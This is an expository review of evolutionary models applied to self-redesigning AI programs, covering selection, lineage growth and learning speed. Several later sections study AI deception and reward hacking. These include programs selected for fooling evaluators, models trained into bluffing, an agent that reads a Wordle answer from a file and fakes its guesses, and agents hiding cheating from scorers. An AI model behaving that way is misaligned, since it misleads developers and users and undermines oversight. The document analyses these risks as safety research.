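Each pronunciation produces five more of its own kind, but listeners often turn "dah-ta" into "day-ta" and seldom do the reverse. If "day-ta" starts at 0.1% of utterances, it rises to about 44% in one step and settles at 86%. When the off-diagonal entries are close to zero, the matrix describes ordinary selection. The diagonal entries then represent reproduction rates, and the others represent mutation. Claidière and colleagues therefore call selection a special case of attraction.

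A matrix without negative entries can also be rewritten as the selection-mutation model y(t+1) = QFy(t). Each row's sum is that type's fitness, and dividing the row by its sum gives the type's transmission probabilities. "Dah-ta" then has a fitness of 9 and turns into "day-ta" in four ninths of cases, while "day-ta" has a fitness of 5.1. Under the Price equation, selection therefore favours "dah-ta", and "day-ta" spreads only because of the transmission term. Claidière and colleagues count only descendants of the same type as reproductive success, so in their accounting the two pronunciations are equally successful. Both accounts give the same future frequencies and differ only in what counts as selection.

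Allowing negative entries goes beyond counting descendants, because no parent has a negative number of them. In one of their examples, each item contributes one item of its own type to the next step and removes a tenth of an item of the other type. If the types start at 60 and 40, the second disappears by the ninth step. Modeling an AI agent that deleted its rivals' copies would also require a negative entry, which a model with fixed fitnesses can't include.

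### Selection or transformation?

Some anthropologists and psychologists have concluded that selection models suit culture badly because people transform what they learn. Henrich and Boyd (2002) set out these objections and replied with formal models. The main result, as summarised by Mesoudi (2020) in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, is that selection can determine where a population ends up, especially when transformation is strong. Strong transformation may reduce a continuous range of variants to a few stable forms. If learners turn every half-remembered tune into one of two familiar melodies, a slight preference for copying one melody can decide which survives.

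Mesoudi also simulated both processes. Each individual had a trait with a value between 0 and 100, starting near 10. Newcomers copied either the highest value in the previous generation or that of a random person, then changed it by an amount that could be skewed upwards. As in Nettle's simulations of singers, either process alone could raise the trait. Mesoudi therefore criticises a study that credited selection with the spread of regular past-tense verbs, because its only evidence was that the regular forms became more common.

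Population size could help to distinguish selective copying from the changes individuals make on their own. In the simulation, selective copying worked faster in larger populations, probably because a larger group tends to contain a more extreme best example. Individual changes do not depend on population size. If self-redesigning programs improved equally fast in small and large populations, that would be some evidence that redesign caused most of the improvement.

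### How far cultural variation is directed

Critics of cultural evolution often argue that culture does not evolve because evolution is blind and culture is not. Mesoudi (2007), in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, replies that these critics confuse foresight with clairvoyance. People predict from past experience and are often wrong, so selection can still act on the results. Thomas Edison, for instance, intended the phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music.

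Biology is also less simple than the critics suppose. When *E. coli* bacteria starve, they activate an enzyme that raises their mutation rate, so a useful mutation is more likely to turn up. The mutations are still blind, because each one is no more likely to be useful than before.

Mesoudi's later review, *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021), rejects both the view that directed variation rules out cultural evolution and the view that cultural variation is blind and only selection gives it direction. It concludes that cultural variation is directed in various ways, and that researchers should pay more attention to each source of direction. This position is more defensible than either extreme, but it leaves open how strongly variation is directed in any particular case. Histories of invention are poor evidence on that question because they mostly record ideas that somebody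 kept, and measuring direction also requires data on the ideas that failed.

### The fluctuation test

In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) tested whether bacteria mutate blindly. When a virus attacks a bacterial culture, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells die, and then often turns cloudy again as resistant cells multiply. Either contact with the virus made a few cells resistant, or a few cells had already mutated before the virus arrived. To find out which, Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures, exposed each to the virus and counted the resistant colonies.

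Suppose each culture starts as one cell and doubles ten times, to 1,024 cells. If contact with the virus gives each cell an independent 1 in 500 chance of becoming resistant, the cultures will average about two resistant cells. The counts will roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Its variance equals its mean, so the variance will also be about two.

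Now suppose instead that cells mutate during growth, and that each new cell has a 1 in 5,000 chance of mutating. The average number of resistant cells is again about two. But a mutation at the first doubling leaves 512 resistant cells, while one at the last doubling leaves only one. Most cultures will contain few resistant cells or none, a rare culture will contain hundreds, and the variance will be about 210.

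Luria and Delbrück found the large fluctuations expected if mutations occur before exposure to the virus. The virus could not have caused such mutations, so the result supported the view that mutation is blind.

This inference is safe for bacteria but not for agents that plan. An agent that expected an attack could make its copies resistant in advance. If only some agents thought of this, and some earlier than others, the number of resistant copies would also vary greatly between populations.

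A test of AI-written variants would therefore have to change what the AI expects. One possible design, proposed here, starts many separate lineages from the same program and has a language model rewrite it. In half the lineages, the experimenters tell the model that they will keep the fastest programs. In the other half, they tell it that they will keep the programs that use the least memory. They save every variant before discarding any, and measure each one's speed and memory use.

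If variation is blind with respect to speed, the same proportion of variants will be faster than their parent in both halves of the experiment. If the proportions were 30% and 12%, the difference of 18 percentage points would measure how far the stated aim directed the changes. The comparison is necessary because a model might speed up most programs whatever the experimenters told it. The experimenters could also state one criterion and select by the other, to see how much direction remains when the model's aim differs from fitness.

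A closer copy of the 1943 test would let the lineages grow for several rounds before announcing any criterion and then count the variants that meet it. Large differences in the counts between lineages would suggest that the successful changes arose early and spread by copying. Similar counts across lineages would be harder to interpret, because separate runs of one language model may produce similar changes even if no criterion is announced.

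### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

The learner's aim comes from outside these models. In guided variation, the environment sets θ, and learners move towards it without choosing it. The strength of learning, a, can evolve. Boyd and Richerson report from their earlier work that natural selection favours leaving copied behaviour unchanged when individual learning is demanding or unreliable and the environment changes, but not too often. However, a changes genetically over many generations, and no learner sets it by considering what will happen to its own pupils.

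The learners also do not plan around the selection they face. A fisherman who knew that newcomers copy whoever catches the most fish might design a hook so that others would copy it. To include such plans, θ would have to depend on what other people do and on what the fisherman expects them to do. Some of the tools for this already exist. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) surveys models of optimising agents that use Bayesian inference (revising beliefs as evidence arrives) and game theory, alongside models of simpler learners.

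The long-run result can change if designers' targets depend, even in a simple way, on other people. Suppose customers prefer programs faster than average, so every designer aims for a speed 10% above the current average. If designers again close a fifth of the gap, the guided variation rule becomes x̄(t+1) = 1.02x̄(t). Average speed then grows by 2% per generation, without levelling off, as long as faster programs remain possible.

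In the cultural models, the thing being copied is also separate from the person reasoning about it, since redesigning a hook does not change the fisherman's ability to judge hooks. If an AI agent redesigned its own copies, θ and a would be inherited traits too.

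## A model of AI systems that design their successors

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models a population of AI programs in which each program proposes its own successors, which propose theirs in turn. Unlike in the models of human culture, the designers are themselves copied, so design ability is inherited along with other traits. Harris asks whether such a population must become better at whatever gets it computing power. He proves that it need not, and then finds conditions under which it does.

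### Programs on a tree

The model starts with one root program, which branches into the designs it might propose. Each of those programs branches in the same way, without end. The equation is still y(t+1) = QFy(t), but Q and F now cover infinitely many programs. An entry in Q is the probability that a program proposes a particular successor, given that it proposes one at all. A program has lower fitness if it often crashes before finishing a design, and zero fitness if it never finishes one.

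People set fitness through the computing they allot. They do not set Q, because they can refuse to run a program's proposals but cannot choose them. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* calls it a "breeder" scenario when humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario when selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Harris's model covers only the breeder scenario.

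Harris uses a tree because he expects redesign to be irreversible. Mutations in DNA are roughly reversible, and a population with a limited number of genotypes usually settles into a stable mixture, where mutation and selection balance. An advanced AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, and later programs would have little reason to recreate the old one. They would be very unlikely to recreate it by accident, because the number of programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. No path on the tree leads back to an earlier program, so the population never settles into a fixed mixture.

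The tree also excludes some ordinary software engineering practices, such as merging code from two lineages or reusing a component from an abandoned branch. Even an exact copy of a program counts as a new point on the tree, because it belongs to a later generation.

### How fitness can fall forever

Suppose that every program designs exactly one successor, which is half as fit as its designer. The fitnesses along this single chain are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each generation consists of only one kind of program, however unfit it is, so selection has no effect. The selection term of the Price equation is zero in every generation, the transmission term is negative, and mean fitness approaches zero.

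Even competent designers in this chain might make each version more accurate when customers want lower cost. Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee that fitness will rise here, because it assumes perfect copying.

### The lineage exponent

A program with low fitness can eventually have more descendants than one with higher fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and always copies itself exactly. Program B has a fitness of 1, but its successor has a fitness of 4 and copies itself exactly. Starting from one copy of each, A has 81 descendants after four generations and B has 64. After five, A has 243 and B has 256, and B's lead keeps growing after that.

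Harris measures this potential with the lineage exponent. Let Zₙ(s) be the size of program n's lineage s generations after it starts with a single copy. The exponent is the limit of the s-th root of that size:

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A lineage's exponent is the long-run average factor by which it multiplies per generation, which is 3 for A and 4 for B. In each generation, a lineage multiplies by the mean fitness of its current members, so the exponent is the geometric mean of those values over time. If a lineage's mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4, it quadruples every two generations and its exponent is 2, although the ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5.

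Some lineages have no exponent. In Harris's example, a chain keeps a fitness of 1 for some time, then 2 for far longer, then 1 for far longer still, and so on, so each period outweighs everything before it. The running geometric mean therefore swings between 1 and 2 forever. To cover such cases, Harris also defines an upper and a lower exponent, the highest and lowest levels the running mean keeps coming back to. These always exist, though they may be infinite.

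A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's. If program m appears k generations after program n, then n's lineage contains all of m's, and so

Zₙ(t + k) ≥ c × Zₘ(t)

where c is the number of copies of m that one copy of n yields after k generations. The constant c may be tiny, but its effect on the average growth factor wears off. If c is 0.001, it halves the average factor over ten generations and lowers it by only 0.7% over a thousand. In the limit it makes no difference, so gₙ ≥ gₘ. The same argument works for the upper and lower exponents. In the earlier example, B has an exponent of 4 before it has designed anything. Its descendants can preserve that potential or lose it, but they cannot add to it.

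If a population is divided into two groups, and the lower exponent of one exceeds the upper exponent of the other, the first group takes over, meaning that its share of the population approaches 100%, however small it was at the start. For example, if one lineage grows by 10% per generation and starts at a thousandth of the size of another that does not grow, it is about 14 times as large as the other after 100 generations.

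When two chains have the same exponent, finer differences in fitness determine which one dominates. Harris compares a chain whose fitness is always 1 with a chain whose fitness in generation t is t/(t + 1). Both have an exponent of 1, but the population on the second chain shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so its share of the total population approaches zero.

### A tree on which one branch survives

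Harris works out every exponent for a tree in which each program has two possible successors, with a 50% chance of each. The root has a fitness of 1. In generation t, one successor is fitter than its parent by 1/2ᵗ and the other is less fit by the same amount. A string of digits identifies each program, with a 1 for every step to the fitter successor and a 0 for every step to the less fit one.

| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent | Eventual share of its lineage |
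|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | approaches 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | approaches 0% |
| 11 | 1.75 | 2 | approaches 100% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.5 | approaches 0% |

A program's exponent equals the fitness that its best line of descendants approaches, which is fₙ + 1/2ᵗ for program n in generation t. It cannot be higher, because no descendant reaches that value. Harris shows that it is not lower by counting only the descendants whose next m digits are all 1. This reduces the count by a factor of two for each of those m steps, but the reduction happens only once, and afterwards every descendant counted has a fitness close to the limit. Choosing a larger m brings the growth factor arbitrarily close to the limit.

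Program 10 is fitter than the root, but its lineage dies out. A single 0 anywhere in the string keeps the exponent below 2, however many 1s follow. Program 1's lineage makes up 50% of the population in the first generation, 75% in the second, 90% in the third and 96% in the fourth.

However, no individual program dominates. Half of the all-1 program's offspring always receive a 0, and the all-1 program's share of the population falls from 50% in the first generation to 17% in the fourth. The branch survives instead, and for any opening run of 1s, however long, almost the whole population will eventually have strings that begin with it. Mean fitness therefore approaches 2, although no program ever reaches that value.

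### A floor under average fitness

Every program in this tree had a good chance of producing a fitter successor. Harris defines a similar condition, called η-preservation (η is the Greek letter eta), which requires every program to have a probability of at least η of proposing a successor no less fit than itself. A program could meet the condition by naming itself as its successor with probability at least η.

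Under this condition, the running geometric mean of the population's fitness cannot stay below η times f*, where f* is the highest fitness that the root's descendants reach or approach. To prove this, Harris starts from any reachable program and counts only the lines of descent along which fitness never drops. Each program on those lines leaves at least as many offspring as the starting program did, and at least a fraction η of those offspring stay on such lines. The counted group therefore grows by a factor of at least η times the starting program's fitness each generation. Since the root's exponent is at least as high as that of any descendant, the lower bound applies to the whole population.

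The floor is low when η is small. If one successor in a hundred preserves its parent's fitness, the floor is 1% of the best reachable value.

Mean fitness also need not converge. In Harris's counterexample, every program on a main chain has a fitness of 1. Each sends a fraction η of its offspring to the next program on the chain and the rest to side branches, whose starting fitness alternates between zero and b from one generation to the next. Programs on side branches with fitness b pass it on to a fraction η of their offspring, and the rest have a fitness of zero. If η and b are both one half, the population's mean fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625, although every generation includes programs with a fitness of 1. The geometric mean of those two values is 0.5, which equals the floor.

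### Locked copies

In the counterexample, half of every good program's offspring have worse designs, and the same is true of its fit descendants. A locked copy, by contrast, is identical to its parent and produces only identical copies. Harris's stronger condition, η-locking, requires at least a fraction η of every program's offspring to be locked copies.

Locking would let mean fitness recover on the chain where each program is half as fit as its designer. Suppose that 10% of each program's offspring are locked. Mean fitness still falls at first, from 1 to 0.55 and then to 0.41, because the unlocked programs are deteriorating. But the locked copies of the root keep their fitness of 1, so their share of the population grows, reaching 45% in the third generation and 80% in the fourth. Mean fitness is back up to 0.86 by the fourth generation and then approaches 1.

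Harris proves that on every tree with η-locking, if the best reachable fitness is finite and above zero, mean fitness converges to it, and so does the fitness of almost every program. Suppose that the best reachable fitness is 10 and η is 0.1. The elite are then the locked copies with fitness above a chosen threshold between 9 and 10, such as 9.5.

1. Programs outside the elite with a fitness of 9.5 or less leave at most 9.5 descendants each.
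2. An unlocked program above 9.5 leaves at most 10 descendants, but at least a tenth of them are locked copies that join the elite. It therefore adds at most 9 to the rest of the population.
3. By steps 1 and 2, everything outside the elite multiplies by at most 9.5 per generation.
4. Since 10 is the best reachable value, some program has a fitness above 9.5, say 9.6. Its locked copies multiply by 9.6 in every generation, and none of their descendants ever leave the elite.

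The elite therefore takes over. The same argument works for thresholds ever closer to 10, so the population's fitness concentrates there.

Nearly all programs are therefore eventually locked ones, which no longer design anything new. Design can still affect which programs win. In another of Harris's examples, a chain of programs with fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keeps producing better locked copies, and each batch eventually loses to a later one. The programs in the chain are a vanishing minority of the population, but all the long-run winners descend from them.

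The theorem describes a limit that may take many generations to approach. If locked copies with a fitness of 10 start out a billion times rarer than locked copies with a fitness of 9, they need about 197 generations to become as common. The model also lets shares become arbitrarily small, whereas a real data centre runs whole programs and might never run a design that has a one-in-a-billion chance. Finally, a locked copy must keep its fitness for as long as it is copied. That is a strong assumption about the people who allot the computing, since a product that users liked one year may disappoint them the next.

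Without an upper limit on fitness, the population need not concentrate on good programs. Harris considers a chain of programs whose fitness rises extremely fast. He leaves the proportions general, but as an example, 10% of each program's offspring could be locked copies, 1% the next program on the chain, and the other 89% designs with zero fitness. Each new program on the chain is so fit that its offspring outnumber all the earlier locked copies. About 89% of the population therefore has zero fitness in each generation, even as mean fitness grows without bound. Harris proves that under η-locking with unlimited fitness, mean fitness must repeatedly reach arbitrarily high values. His paper leaves open whether it can also keep returning to low ones.

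### Usefulness and deception

Because high fitness does not guarantee usefulness to people, Harris treats a program's usefulness as a random quantity whose average, μ(f), depends on its fitness f. If μ is continuous and bounded, and the conditions of the locking theorem hold, the population's expected usefulness converges to μ(f*). This is the average usefulness of the highest-scoring programs, which may be lower than that of programs with lower scores. For example, if chatbots become more helpful up to a score of 8 but gain the last two points by flattery, the population still evolves toward a score of 10.

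The guarantee fails if a single bad program can do unlimited harm. Harris illustrates this by setting usefulness equal to the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity when fitness is zero. Expected usefulness may then be minus infinity even if the share of unfit programs in the population shrinks toward zero.

To model deception, Harris describes each program by its capability and its strategy for deceiving evaluators. A program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from each. The two traits also vary independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With η-locking and bounded fitness, both contributions then converge to their highest reachable values.

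The proof needs only the locking theorem and some arithmetic. Suppose capability can add at most 6 points to fitness and deception at most 4. Because the two vary independently, some line of descent comes arbitrarily close to both maximums, so the best reachable total is 10. By the locking theorem, mean fitness approaches 10. If deception's average contribution stayed at 3, mean fitness could not exceed 9, so that contribution must approach 4.

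This result depends largely on usefulness and deception being independent. Suppose instead that a program has to divide a fixed amount of effort between them, and earns 6 points if all of it goes into useful work or 4 if all of it goes into deception. The best total is now 6, and deception disappears. If the evaluators were easier to fool and gave 8 points for pure deception, usefulness would disappear instead. Total fitness reaches its maximum in all these cases, but the available designs determine how much deception that maximum contains.

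Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, replaces independence with an adjustable correlation between a belief's score on an alignment test and its true value to the world. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and models with better scores leave more copies. Eicher counts a belief as deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not it misleads anyone. When scores and true values were unrelated, about 35% of beliefs in the final populations were deceptive, compared with an expected 25% at the start. When they matched perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. In more elaborate simulations, deception fell significantly without loss of test performance only when better evaluators, tests that adapted to the population and a supply of new beliefs were combined. Harris's extreme result therefore depends on his assumptions, but a milder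 form of the problem occurs without them.

### Would automated scoring help?

Harris tentatively concludes that removing human judgement from the fitness function could reduce selection for programs that deceive people. People might instead allocate computing power to programs according to how well they perform a well-defined computational task. He grants that this would still leave the problem of reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted.

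Within the model, the conclusion is true almost by definition. If no human judgement affects fitness, fooling a human evaluator does not increase fitness. Eicher also cites evidence that human judgement rewards something close to deception: assistants trained on human feedback systematically prefer answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones. But removing the reward for deception does not penalise it. If deception contributes nothing to fitness in Harris's model, the frequency of each deceptive strategy depends only on Q, and a population that starts out deceptive may remain so.

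Automated scoring can also teach a model to make false statements that would mislead a human reader. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models to judge whether short Python functions contained a bug. A model could answer that a function had a bug and give an input meant to make it fail, which the scoring program then checked. It could also answer that the function was correct, which testing can never fully confirm. The program gave a reward of r for a valid failing input and b for every answer of "correct", whether or not it was true.

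On a buggy function, the honest answer receives an average reward of pr, where p is the model's chance of finding a valid failing input, while the bluff always receives b. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that honesty would survive if pr/b was above 1. One of the code models found valid inputs 73.5% of the time before this training, so with r = 1, a reward above 0.735 for "correct" should favour bluffing. They tested the rule in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and a task where models could decline to answer mathematics problems. Honesty did not collapse in any run that started with pr/b above 1.

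When the ratio was below 1, honesty usually collapsed, though a model could escape this if it improved fast enough. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four models became less honest and then recovered, giving the honest verdict in 68–85% of the cases where bluffing was possible. In four control runs, the honest verdict earned a random reward with the same initial average, so getting better at the task did not increase the reward, and honesty collapsed in all four. On the same kind of puzzle, a simple classifier fitted before training could still identify the true answer from a collapsed model's internal activity. The model still had the information, so its answers can fairly be called bluffs.

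Bottman and Oblomkov designed this reward to reinforce a claim that nobody had checked. On the logic puzzles, when they rewarded only answers with a valid proof, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout. Honesty in these experiments depended on what the scoring program could verify, and removing people from the scoring was not enough to secure it. The experiments trained individual models, not populations, but the same rewards would count as fitness in Harris's model.

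Cheating a test is also hard to distinguish from deceiving a person. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, lists deception as one form of it and includes cases where a model hides how it got a result. In one example, an agent playing Wordle reads the answer from a file and then invents plausible guesses. The same habit of covering tracks might work equally well on people. Selection for the ability to deceive machines would then also increase the ability to deceive humans, and vice versa. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, adds that when reward hacking exploits a metric during training, the resulting high scores can later mislead developers and users about what the system can do.

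Agents that OpenAI tested in the summer of 2026 fit Harris's distinction better. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, some agents targeted automated scoring systems to hide evidence of cheating, while OpenAI reported "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". This is weak evidence about selection because such observations do not establish how the agents came to behave as they did, as Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Alignment by Socialization*.

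Scoring only task performance can also favour agents that disregard rules, even when no one is deceived. In a model by Brennan and colleagues, each copy of an agent either completes its task or observes a rule of conduct. If the environment rewards only completion, a lineage in which 20% of copies observe the rule grows 20% less per generation than one that ignores it, and after ten generations it is about a ninth of the size. In Lo and Zhao's model, more search with a bad score only speeds up convergence on the wrong behaviour.

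Harris's advice is therefore a sound way to remove one incentive but a poor general defence against deceptive systems. It is most persuasive when a computer can check the whole result, such as a formal proof, and least persuasive when a program can earn credit for a claim the test cannot verify.

### How much foresight the model contains

The model leaves out the programs' intentions. A program's column of Q follows from its code, the computer's instruction set and a supply of pseudo-random numbers. The model treats a program that reasons for a week about its successor the same way as one that follows a crude rule if their columns match.

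Selection nevertheless favours what a far-sighted designer would choose. In the example of A and B, program B may have given up present income to invest in its successor, or it may have produced the better design by accident. Its lineage wins either way, because selection on the lineage exponent favours long-run success, planned or not. If AI lineages became good at producing successful successors, that would therefore not show that their members were thinking about the future.

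The programs cannot react to changing conditions. A program's design probabilities can depend on its own ancestry, since each point on the tree has only one line of ancestors and the program's code could include a record of them, but not on which rivals are common. Programs do not communicate or form coalitions, and programs and people do not respond to each other's behaviour. The model also excludes, for instance, an agent that stops copying itself because memory has become scarce. Harris names all these omissions and suggests evolutionary game theory as a source of tools for some of them.

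The model can partly accommodate programs whose designs depend on the population around them. Each program on the tree belongs to a single generation, and the model computes the whole population exactly from the root. One could therefore work out how each program would respond to the population it meets and enter those probabilities in Q. The theorems would then hold for that history, as long as the conditions on locked copies also held. But filling in Q would require knowing in advance how every program reasons about the others, and Harris's model takes Q as given.

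## A model comparing selection, inherited learning and self-directed search

Harris leaves the entries in Q unspecified, so his theorems cannot show how much faster a population improves when its members direct their own changes. Lo and Zhao, who study finance at MIT, use a less general model that is simple enough to calculate this. Each program in the model chooses between two actions, and an inherited number, f, sets the probability that it chooses the first. One population can adapt only by selection, another can also learn, and a third can also search for improvements. Lo and Zhao calculate how many generations each population needs to recover after the environment changes.

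### Why matching the odds maximises growth

In each generation, all programs face the same environment, which is in one of two states that none of them can predict. In state α, which occurs with probability p, each program that chose action a leaves m descendants and those that chose action b leave none. In state β, only the programs that chose b leave descendants.

In a large lineage, a fraction f of the members choose a. The lineage therefore multiplies by mf in state α and by m(1 − f) in state β. Because these factors multiply over the generations, the right measure of growth is the average logarithm of the factor:

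I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero only when f = p. A lineage therefore grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds.

Suppose α occurs 80% of the time and m is 2. A lineage with f = 0.8 grows by about 21% per generation in the long run. With f = 0.95 it grows by about 5%, and with f = 0.5 it does not grow. If every member chooses a, the lineage doubles each generation until β occurs, which takes five generations on average, and then dies out.

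For any single program, matching is a worse policy than always picking a. Brennan and colleagues point out that a matching program picks the successful action only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while one that always picks a succeeds 80% of the time. Selection favours matching anyway, because the risk is common to all the copies, and a lineage whose copies all pick the same action eventually loses them all.

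The result is sensitive to two assumptions that matter for AI. The first is that all programs face the same state. If each program faced its own state, as when separate customers judge separate copies, always choosing a would be best. If programs shared a state only half the time, the best f would be 0.88. The second assumption is the size of the penalty for a wrong choice. If programs that chose a in state β kept a tenth of their usual descendants, the best f would be 0.89, and if they kept a fifth or more, it would be 1.

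Matching also works only if the copies act differently. A companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), shows that a lineage gains nothing from mixing two actions if all its members take the same one in each generation. In the 80% example, a lineage whose members all made the same choice, picking a with probability 0.8, would last about three generations on average, compared with five if they always picked a. Copies of one AI model with identical instructions may well act alike.

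### Growth regret

The growth that a lineage loses by not matching the odds is its growth regret:

R(f) = I(p) − I(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the environment's probabilities with the lineage's, and it is zero only when they are equal. It also gives how much growth a gambler's fortune loses when the bets follow the wrong probabilities, a link that goes back to John Kelly's 1956 work on betting.

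If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, regret is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8% less per generation than one that matches. If f is 0.5, regret is only 0.020. Halving the distance between f and p cuts regret to about a quarter because, near the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of that distance. Brennan and colleagues calculate that even a regret of 0.01 leaves a lineage about 37% as large as a matching one after 100 generations.

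When a population contains two lineages, its regret depends only on their average behaviour. For example, if half the programs have f = 0.5 and half have f = 0.7, the population has no regret at p = 0.6, although neither lineage matches p. Regret can therefore fall because programs change their behaviour or because one lineage displaces another.

### Three ways to recover from a change

At the start, the probability of α changes permanently from p_old to p_new. A small fraction of the population, the adapted lineage, already has f = p_new and keeps it. The rest, the maladapted lineage, start with f = p_old. Selection operates under all three mechanisms, which differ in what happens to the maladapted lineage's behaviour.

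Under Darwinian evolution, descendants inherit f unchanged. Average behaviour improves only as the adapted lineage becomes more common.

Under Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted lineage also follows the guided variation rule from models of human culture. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap to p_new and passes on the result. The parameter λ combines how much a program learns with how faithfully its descendants inherit what it learned.

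Under agent-directed evolution, the maladapted lineage produces n variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap to p_new, drawn uniformly between zero and ρ. An outside evaluator identifies the variant closest to p_new, and learning then closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap. A higher ρ makes the problem easier, because each variant can close more of the gap, although Lo and Zhao call ρ the difficulty of the problem.

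Suppose f is 0.40, the target is 0.60 and ρ is 0.5. Three variants might close 10%, 25% and 40% of the gap, giving values of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48. The evaluator picks 0.48. If λ is 0.10, learning then raises it to 0.492, which the next generation inherits.

### How fast each mechanism works

In the main numerical example, the probability of α rises from 0.40 to 0.60, one program in 10,000 is already adapted, λ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5. The table gives the long-run rate at which regret declines and the average number of generations until it falls to a given fraction of its starting value, from 200,000 simulations. Δ is the adapted lineage's initial growth advantage, which equals the regret of the old behaviour, 0.081. G is the average value of −log(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

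| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Generations to 1% of initial regret | Generations to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.162 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 1.43 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Every rate contains a factor of two because regret shrinks with the square of the remaining gap.

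Simple counting reproduces the Darwinian figure. Each generation in state α multiplies the ratio of adapted to maladapted programs by 1.5 (0.60/0.40), and each generation in state β divides it by the same factor. To cut regret to 1%, the adapted lineage must grow to about 90% of the population, which takes 29 more generations of α than of β. Since α occurs 60% of the time, its lead over β grows by one every five generations on average, so reaching 29 takes about 145 generations.

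About 115 of those generations pass before the adapted lineage makes up half the population. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. It grows with the logarithm of the lineage's initial rarity, so starting from one program in a million would lengthen the wait to about 200 generations. If no program were adapted at the start, the population would never recover, because the model has no mutation to supply the missing behaviour.

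Learning removes the delay because the common programs improve themselves, so rare ones don't have to replace them. In the example, their f rises from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438, and after 22 generations about a tenth of the original gap remains. As with the fishermen's hooks, learning needs no initial variation, and it weakens selection by making the lineages alike. The adapted lineage typically becomes only about one and a half times as common as it was at the start, so almost all the improvement falls under the transmission term of the Price equation.

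The delay has a lasting effect on population size. Under Darwinian evolution, nearly all the eventual population descends from the original one program in 10,000, so it ends up about 10,000 times smaller than a population that had matched from the start. The learning population typically ends up only about a third smaller.

Most of the gain from search comes from assuming an additional step in the right direction. With one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the variant only adds a second round of learning. That alone cuts the number of generations from 22 to 6.2, and a Lamarckian population with λ of about 0.34 would have the same long-run rate. Choosing among ten variants accounts only for the further drop to 3.9.

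The length of a generation also matters. In the coevolution paper, Lo and Zhao treat an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which takes about three months to a year. At that rate, 145 generations would take at least 36 years, and the odds would probably change in that time. Programs that a computer rewrites and tests every ten minutes would go through 145 generations in about a day.

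### When learning is too slow

Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed evolution has the highest long-run rate, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution, if

λ > 1 − exp(−Δ)

In the example, the threshold is 0.078, so a λ of 0.10 is just enough. This condition applies only to the comparison between learning and selection. Agent-directed evolution always has a higher rate than Lamarckian evolution because it is the same process with an extra step.

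Very weak learning can be worse than none. If λ is 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to cut its regret to 1%, while the Darwinian population takes 145. The weak learners improve too slowly to reach the target soon, but fast enough to reduce the advantage of the adapted lineage that would otherwise have replaced them.

The condition concerns long-run rates, however, and when adapted programs are rare, even fairly weak learning can reach a practical target sooner than selection. If λ is 0.05, the condition fails, and the Darwinian population has the higher long-run rate. But the learning population still cuts its regret to 1% of its initial value in about 45 generations, because it does not have to wait for a rare lineage to spread. Selection would overtake it only after regret had fallen below a trillionth of that value.

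### What the learner and the evaluator must know

The speeds depend on the maladapted lineage always moving towards p_new. But p_new is a probability, and in each generation the lineage can observe only whether α or β occurred. Brennan and colleagues model a learner that estimates the odds by counting past outcomes. Its expected regret after t observations is about 1/(2t), which declines much more slowly than regret does at the exponential rates in the table. Such a learner would need about 620 observations, one per generation, to get down to 1% of the example's initial regret, while the Lamarckian population needs 22 generations.

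A learner could gather observations faster if many copies faced separate states in the same generation. But those separate risks would also make matching less valuable, so the target would change.

Training may also lead towards the wrong kind of behaviour. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in a simulated environment with 144 situations, each with its own odds. A network that learned to predict which action would be rewarded, and kept training on its whole history, had a regret of only 0.0011 after 20,000 generations. Two networks that learned by reinforcement, repeating rewarded actions, had regrets of 1.1 and 1.3 that were still rising. They were learning to choose the likelier action every time, which is best for a single copy but ruinous for a lineage whose copies share the same risks. These networks are much smaller than language models, but they show that learning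 from rewards does not automatically lead towards p_new.

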